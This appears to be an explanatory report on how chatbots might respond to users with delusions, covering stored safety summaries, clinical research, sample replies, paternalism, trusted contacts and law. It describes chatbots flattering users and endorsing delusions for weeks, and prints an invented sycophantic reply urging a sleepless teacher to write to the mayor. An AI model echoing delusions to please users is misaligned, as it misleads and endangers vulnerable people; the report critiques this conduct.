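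OpenAI's system stores short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. The company says it keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, and doesn't use them to personalise ChatGPT. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Errors matter more in a stored note than in a single reply because they can affect later conversations. For example, if a note recorded a fictional character's suicide plan as the user's own, ChatGPT might become oddly cautious with her for weeks.

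A record suggesting that someone may be psychotic is also sensitive. Hackers could steal it, a court could demand it, and the person might never learn it existed. Keeping such records would make some users' belief that a technology company is watching them partly true. People who know about the records may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one with weaker safeguards.

Akpinar and colleagues propose that companies analyse the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages and test their detectors on artificial or public data, so that staff don't routinely read private conversations. Companies would also encrypt the results, limit who can see them, delete them when no longer needed, and never use them to judge a particular user.

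These protections are harder to maintain when a company tracks a belief across chats, because it has to link the flags to one person's account. Analysing only the chatbot's replies hides little, since a reply agreeing that the neighbours are spies reveals what the user believes. A company could store only a running score, delete it after a month and let users see it. That would limit the harm from leaks and mistakes, but it would miss some slower cases, since the early stage of a psychotic illness can last for years.

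## How an assistant could respond without paternalism

A detector that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still prompt a more careful reply. Clinicians know a good deal about replying to people with delusions, but they developed their methods for human professionals, not for a chatbot that may have already encouraged the belief for weeks.

### Neither agreeing nor arguing

Clinicians may strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it, or lose the patient's trust by attacking it. Aquilina and colleagues describe the recommended approach as "non-collusive empathy". The clinician acknowledges what the experience is like without agreeing with the belief, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. If a man says he lies awake listening for the gas his neighbours are pumping through the wall, a nurse might say that this must be exhausting, without saying that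 there is any gas. Carlbring and Andersson argue that chatbots' tendency to agree with users conflicts with clinical guidelines on responding to delusions.

Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, recorded five psychiatrists meeting 14 newly admitted patients at a hospital in Rome. They found 296 passages about delusions. In 127, the psychiatrist asked the patient to describe the belief, and in 52, the psychiatrist and patient discussed the patient's feelings, behaviour or reasons for being in hospital. Neither approach caused conflict, and the questions sometimes uncovered danger. One patient who believed worms were eating their body was putting hydrochloric acid on their skin to kill them.

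In the other 117 passages, the psychiatrist challenged the belief or suggested another explanation, and this sometimes made patients defend their belief. One patient, asked if there was the slightest chance of being wrong, replied "I am not wrong at all". Zangrilli and colleagues measured no outcomes, so they can't say whether the questioning did lasting harm. They suggest being cautious at a first meeting and leaving most of the questioning until the patient trusts the psychiatrist.

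A chatbot has less reason than a psychiatrist to wait before disagreeing. The patients in Rome were in hospital and would see their psychiatrist again, whereas a chatbot user might resign from a job in the morning and never return to the conversation. A psychiatrist who only asks questions has not endorsed anything, but if a chatbot has agreed with a user for three weeks and then only asks sympathetic questions, the user will probably assume that it still agrees.

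How a clinician disagrees also matters. In *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, Lüllmann and Lincoln (2013) asked healthy students to imagine being certain that someone was monitoring their phone, then to consult a clinician, played by a psychology student in a white coat. The clinician told half of the students that the belief was false and a symptom of mental illness, and told the others that their fear was understandable and that many people have similar thoughts.

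The students who heard the understanding reply were more willing to accept psychological treatment and to see that clinician again, but no more or less willing to take medication. After hearing both replies, 28 described the other one as invalidating or offensive, but seven felt that the understanding one had confirmed their paranoid thoughts. Patients may react differently from these healthy students, who were mostly young women studying psychology. Even so, if about one in eleven listeners mistakes sympathy for agreement after a single conversation, a chatbot that offers sympathy repeatedly needs to say clearly that it doesn't share the belief.

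The clinician in the experiment also mentioned times she had felt watched herself. A chatbot can't honestly do that, but it can say that such feelings are common.

Telling someone they are ill is also different from disagreeing with them. The grading rules in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* don't count a suggestion that the user has symptoms as a challenge to the delusion. This makes sense, because telling the man he may be unwell gives him no reason to doubt that there is gas.

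### Curiosity, other explanations and small tests

Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis treats a delusion as an explanation that the patient and therapist can examine together. Suppose a man believes that strangers on buses plan to attack him, so he keeps his hood up and sits by the door. The therapist asks what he has noticed, what he concluded from that and what else could explain it. For instance, people may look at him because he keeps staring at them.

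They then design a small test. He predicts that if he lowers his hood, someone will follow him off the bus. He rides two stops with it down, and they compare what happened with his prediction. His usual precautions had kept him from finding out whether the prediction was true, because each safe journey seemed to prove that the hood worked.

This therapy has a small average benefit. *A life more ordinary* puts its effect on persecutory delusions at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At 0.3, the average treated patient would do better than about 62% of untreated patients, compared with 50% if the therapy had no effect.

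The Feeling Safe programme is a newer version in which patients choose what to work on, such as sleep, worry or self-confidence, before testing whether feared situations are safe. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues randomly assigned 130 patients with long-lasting persecutory delusions to the programme or to befriending (*Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, 2021). In befriending, the same psychologists acted like a good friend, talking mainly about everyday subjects and never confronting the patient.

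| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average conviction at the start | 87% | 86% |
| Average conviction after six months | 49% | 60% |
| Patients less than 50% sure after six months | 51% | 35% |
| Average conviction after twelve months | 50% | 59% |

After adjustment for differences at the start, Feeling Safe reduced conviction by 10.7 percentage points more than befriending did (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8). Chance could explain both the difference in how many patients became less than 50% sure and the difference in conviction after a year.

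Freeman and colleagues report that the programme had an effect on conviction of 0.86 standard deviations, almost three times the figure for ordinary cognitive therapy. They used the standard deviation of scores at the start, which was small because only patients who were at least 60% sure of their delusion could join. Using the much larger standard deviation after six months would give about 0.34. The programme clearly helped, but the 0.86 figure exaggerates its advantage over older therapies if their trials calculated the effect differently.

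Conviction also fell by 27 points among the patients who received befriending. There was no untreated group, so some of them might have improved anyway. The result is still encouraging for chatbot design because it suggests that friendly conversation mostly about other things need not strengthen a delusion.

Only one patient completed the module on reasoning, while 20 completed the one on sleep and 56 the one on feeling safe. The improvement therefore owed little to training in reasoning. Patients in the programme did become more willing to accept that they might be mistaken, and this change statistically accounted for 94% of the programme's effect on conviction. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because a person who admits they might be wrong is, almost by definition, less certain.

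A chatbot could copy some of these techniques, but the trial doesn't show that they would work for a chatbot. Patients spent about 20 hours with a clinical psychologist, and 96% had a prescription for antipsychotics. All had persecutory delusions, whereas the delusions in chatbot cases are more often grandiose. A man who is afraid to take the bus has a reason to find out whether it is safe, but someone who is delighted to think they have solved physics may not want to test the idea.

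### Can a chatbot talk someone out of a false belief?

The best evidence that an assistant can respond without paternalism comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, but barely changed among people who discussed something else with the chatbot. The effect was still present two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up less than 50% sure of their theory.

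These results may not apply to delusions. The chatbot could cite public evidence about the moon landings or the September 11 attacks, but a delusion can concern a private event for which there is none, such as why a colleague coughed when a particular man walked in. The participants were members of the public who could still change their minds, while about half of patients with delusions can't accept that they might be mistaken. The chatbot had not spent weeks agreeing with the theory, and it was not part of the theory. A user who believes that a chatbot is sending secret messages may interpret its counterarguments as another secret message.

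Allan Brooks was more like the participants in this experiment, because he kept asking for his belief to be checked and gave it up when Gemini's response cast doubt on it. Chatbots are therefore more likely to help people like him, or people whose unusual ideas are not yet fixed, than people with long-standing delusions.

### Three replies to a sleepless user

In an invented example, a teacher has spent three weeks developing an equation with a chatbot that often called it a breakthrough. At four in the morning, she writes that the chatbot has confirmed that her equation predicts earthquakes. She hasn't slept for two nights and feels wonderful. In a few hours she will resign from her job and tell the mayor to evacuate the city.

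A reply that endorses her belief might be: "You've seen what a century of seismologists missed. No wonder you can't sleep! Let's draft your letter to the mayor while there's still time." This treats her sleeplessness as a sign of genius and makes a dangerous plan seem urgent.

A dismissive reply might be: "This is a delusion, and you are showing signs of mania. I can't discuss your equation any further. Please contact a psychiatrist." The diagnosis might be right, but her messages aren't enough to confirm it. The reply also gives her no reason to doubt the equation and leaves out the chatbot's part in encouraging her.

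A better reply would be:

"I don't think your equation can predict earthquakes. I shouldn't have called it a breakthrough earlier, because we never tested it against any records. My agreement isn't evidence that it works. I can see how much this matters to you, and how frightening it must be to think that people will die if you say nothing. But two nights without sleep would affect anyone's judgement, even if they felt fine. I don't think you should resign or write to the mayor tonight. I hope you can sleep, but if you can't, I'd ring a doctor in the morning. Once you've rested, a seismologist could check the equation. Is there someone you could call now to keep you company?"

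The reply begins with the disagreement so that she can't mistake the sympathy for support. It then withdraws the earlier praise, because that praise may be most of her evidence. Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models in their test often acknowledged their earlier mistakes like this, so that the change would not feel like a betrayal. Weaker models sometimes tried to reduce the harm while still accepting the delusion, which here might mean suggesting that she evacuate only one district.

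An apology could also backfire. Some people who donated their chat logs feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and a user with that fear might decide that the company had forced the chatbot to lie. The chatbot can reduce this risk by giving reasons the user can check for herself, such as that neither of them ever looked at an earthquake catalogue.

The assistant can ask her to wait until she has slept without asking her to give up the idea, because if the equation works, it will still work the next day. Sleep also helps whether she is manic, merely exhausted or right, though someone who is manic may be unable to sleep and will need a doctor quickly.

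The outside check has to come from someone who understands the subject. Brooks's friends, for example, could not judge his mathematics. She could also run a test herself by writing down the date, place and size of the next three earthquakes before they happen. Vague predictions would be worse than none, because small earthquakes happen somewhere every day and she could count almost any as a success.

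OpenAI has published a model reply to the user who believed that aircraft were stealing his thoughts. It says it takes his fear seriously, states that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, teaches him a breathing exercise and suggests he talk to a doctor, friend or relative. The reply is honest and kind, but it ends by inviting him to keep talking to ChatGPT and asking what frightens him most. Continuing the conversation might comfort someone who is alone at night, but it could also make it easier to put off calling anyone.

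It may be hard for a chatbot to be warm and disagree at the same time. Aquilina and colleagues cite research in which training a model to be warmer made it more likely to endorse incorrect beliefs. A company that only adds sympathy to its chatbot's replies could therefore make the problem worse.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Withholding something from a person can also be paternalistic. Stopping the teacher from evacuating a city mainly protects other people, so it needs a different justification from stopping her from resigning.

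The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would interfere with a self-harming choice only if it is not substantially voluntary, for example because the person is confused, deceived or seriously ill. He might also interfere briefly to find out whether the choice is voluntary. A hard paternalist would sometimes overrule a free and informed choice too. The usual example is John Stuart Mill's man about to cross an unsafe bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him long enough to make sure he knows the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, only a hard paternalist would hold him back.

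Doctors and courts ask a similar question when they assess capacity, a person's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, they must presume that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision doesn't prove otherwise. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice.

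A delusion can affect one decision and leave others untouched. The teacher may know that resigning would end her salary, but if she is certain that the city will soon be destroyed, she can't give that fact its proper weight. She could still be capable of choosing a new phone contract that same night. A chatbot can't reliably judge her capacity to decide from her messages, so companies should prefer measures that would be acceptable even if she had full capacity.

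Honest disagreement meets that standard because it removes none of her options and gives her information she needs to choose between them. Withholding praise she enjoys isn't paternalistic if the chatbot does it because the praise would be false, not to protect her. Hiding its real assessment because she seems fragile would be closer to paternalism. A company owes honesty to every user, so it doesn't need to work out who is ill first.

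### Measures beyond disagreement

Companies can do more than disagree, but stronger measures interfere more and need a better justification:

| Measure | Does it limit choice? | Does it need consent? | Is it justified when capacity is in doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | No | No | Yes, and when capacity is not in doubt |
| Break prompts | Hardly, if the user can dismiss them | Not if they are dismissible | Yes; a short enforced pause may be too |
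| Changed model behaviour | Somewhat | Notice at least; consent if it lasts | Usually, if it is temporary and open |
| Contacting someone | It takes away control over private information | Yes, preferably in advance | Without consent, only in serious and immediate danger |
| Ending access | Yes | Yes, unless others are at risk | Rarely |

**Break prompts.** OpenAI shows reminders to take a break during long sessions, and Olisaeloka and colleagues also suggest messages that encourage sleep. These prompts are easy to justify, but whether they work is less clear. A man who ignores his family's pleas to go to bed can easily dismiss a pop-up. Locking him out until morning would be more effective but also more intrusive. Feinberg's argument could support a pause of a few hours while a user's capacity is in doubt, but not an indefinite one.

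A limit on chatbot use, such as a bedtime, is not paternalistic if the user chose it, even if she later finds it annoying. According to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), the American Psychological Association advises patients to check what a chatbot tells them and to cap their use so that it doesn't replace sleep, work or time with other people.

A company can give a chatbot extra instructions, which reduced delusional language in experiments with simulated users. It can also move the conversation to another model, as OpenAI does with some sensitive conversations. Someone who values a particular model's personality can feel as if a friend has been replaced mid-conversation. A secret change could also confirm a paranoid user's suspicions.

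Safeguards can also stigmatize users. A novelist who learns that the company moved her to a "safer" model may conclude that it thinks she is mentally ill, and stop confiding in anyone about her real worries. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend telling users when and why a safeguard is active. The explanation can describe the conversation without diagnosing the person, for example by saying that long conversations make the chatbot less reliable. Making ordinary replies more honest for everyone would avoid singling anyone out.

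It may not always be necessary to change models. In the tests by Nicholls and colleagues, the safer models used their existing relationship with the user to support their advice, and intervened more strongly when they had more of the earlier conversation. A user might accept a warning from a chatbot she knows that she would ignore from an unfamiliar one. But the researchers played the user themselves, so they could not test whether real users would listen.

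**Contacting someone.** A relative can do things a chatbot can't, such as visit, notice that the user hasn't eaten and take them to a doctor. But the relative may be abusive, or may be the supposed persecutor in the delusion. A message from a technology company could then put the user in danger or seem to confirm the plot. Most people flagged by a detector would not be in crisis, so contacting relatives automatically would expose many healthy users' private conversations. Contact without consent is easier to defend when the user has described a specific and immediate plan to kill themselves or someone else.

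**Ending access.** Closing an account may do little to protect anyone. Sim reports in *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots* that the attacker in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had talked to ChatGPT about violence, and that OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. The attacker then opened another one. Sim doesn't describe a delusion in this case, but a deluded user could get round a ban just as easily or move to a more agreeable chatbot.

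A ban can also remove a source of comfort. For Jim, the sign-maker who believed Grok was alive, the laptop was the only thing that kept him still. The chatbot was probably harming him, but taking it away without a replacement could have made him more agitated. In 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but told them not to use it if the user might be at immediate risk of harming themselves or others.

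Hospitals can restrict access to chatbots with better safeguards than companies can. In the case of the British man whose care plan included "no ChatGPT", doctors had assessed him in person, under a law that gives patients a right of appeal. Even then, Shah and Morrin recommend discussing such restrictions with the patient. A company that bans someone on the basis of a transcript has not assessed them in person and usually offers no independent appeal.

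### Is doing nothing more respectful?

Companies can't simply leave adults alone to believe what they like, because a chatbot's replies will influence users whichever way the company trains it. In experiments, a single flattering exchange made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval has chosen that influence, even if it didn't intend the result.

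A company may profit from a chatbot that agrees with its users. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. A company that sees human contact as competition can't present its chatbot's agreeableness as neutral respect for users.

This argument makes companies responsible for their chatbots' influence, but it doesn't entitle them to correct users however they like. A company that used its chatbot to steer millions of people towards approved opinions would threaten their independence much more than flattery does. The teacher can argue with a chatbot that says her equation is untested, but not with one that quietly changes the subject whenever she mentions earthquakes. Disagreeing openly and giving reasons is therefore more respectful than hidden steering, even when the steering would work better.

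### Instructions written in advance

People who have been ill before can decide, while well, how they want a chatbot to respond to them if they become ill again. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) proposes that patients and clinicians write "digital safety plans" together. According to *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025), a plan could list the themes of earlier delusions and the person's early warning signs, and give the chatbot permission to intervene gently if these return. It could also include a message from the person to their future self.

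The case of the 26-year-old woman who believed she was in contact with her dead brother shows how this might work. After her first episode, she could have listed lost sleep in her plan as a warning sign and messages from her brother as a theme. Both returned three months later. If she had mentioned a sleepless journey and then her brother, the chatbot could have shown her the note she had written telling herself to call her psychiatrist.

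Her case also shows how a plan could fail. During the relapse she believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her, so she might have taken a note in her own words as proof that it had stolen her thoughts. Responding to every mention of her brother would also be cruel if she were grieving but well. A safer plan would require two signs together, and would have a person she trusts deliver the message if the chatbot has become part of the delusion.

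A harder problem is what to do if she cancels the plan as she becomes ill. Philosophers call an agreement to be overruled later a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. Letting her cancel instantly could remove the plan just when she needs it, but never letting her cancel would leave her stuck with it even if she changed her mind while healthy. As a compromise, cancellation could take effect after two days, and her doctor could get a message if she had agreed to that in advance. This would interfere with what she wants at the time, but her earlier consent makes it much easier to justify than a rule imposed by the company.

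These plans are still proposals, and they can't help people who don't know they are at risk. At Vanderbilt, researchers linked chatbot use to psychosis in 28 patients. Of these, 17 were in their first episode, so they would probably have had no earlier delusions to list.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement that is already in use. An adult can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and aim to do so within an hour. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message includes no part of the conversation.

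This design addresses several objections to contacting relatives. The user chooses the contact, is warned before a message may be sent, and keeps the details private. But it covers only self-harm, so the teacher's plan to resign and evacuate a city would not trigger it. Users can also remove the contact at any time, which protects their freedom but lets someone with growing paranoia disable the safeguard.

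If OpenAI extended trusted contacts to cover delusions, its reviewers would have to make a harder judgement. A user's statement that they plan to kill themselves is usually clear, while a strange belief might be religion, fiction or an unusual but true story. A user could make the judgement easier by choosing the trigger in advance, such as three nights of heavy use plus talk of a secret mission. The contact would then receive a warning the user had asked for, and no reviewer would have to decide whether the user was psychotic.

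### Company policies and the law

Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress, and should respond safely and empathetically to possible delusions or mania. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. These automated scores came from OpenAI's own test, which did not measure whether users became less deluded. Clinicians who compared 677 replies found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

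Any two of the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was good in 71% to 77% of cases, depending on the subject. If each had approved 70% of replies at random, they would have agreed 58% of the time. Companies therefore can't settle every hard case by asking an expert, and should be wary of training a chatbot to follow a single approved script.

Anthropic's published instructions for Claude in 2025 resembled the approach in the teacher's example. If a user seemed to be losing touch with reality, Claude was supposed to avoid reinforcing the user's beliefs and to share its concerns openly, without sugar-coating them or treating the user like a child. It could also suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusted.

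American laws on companion chatbots focus on suicide and self-harm. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar suicide-prevention procedure. It also requires companies to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break. Neither law specifies how a company should respond to a delusion, and a reminder that the chatbot is a machine would not help someone who believes the machine is conscious.

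Honest disagreement is also probably less legally risky for an assistant than imitating therapy. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025. A chatbot that guided a user through a course of tests for a persecutory delusion might break that law, but one that said it disagreed and suggested seeing a doctor probably would not.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a chatbot that kept a psychotic user talking by endorsing the delusion. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot that flatters all its users exploits a disability, and whether the flattery caused the harm. Even doctors with the full chat log find that difficult to establish.

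Olisaeloka and colleagues want companies to keep monitoring their chatbots after release and to report harm, as drug companies do with side effects. Such a system should also record harm caused by the safeguards, such as when a chatbot treats a stalking victim as paranoid or a user becomes suicidal after losing access.
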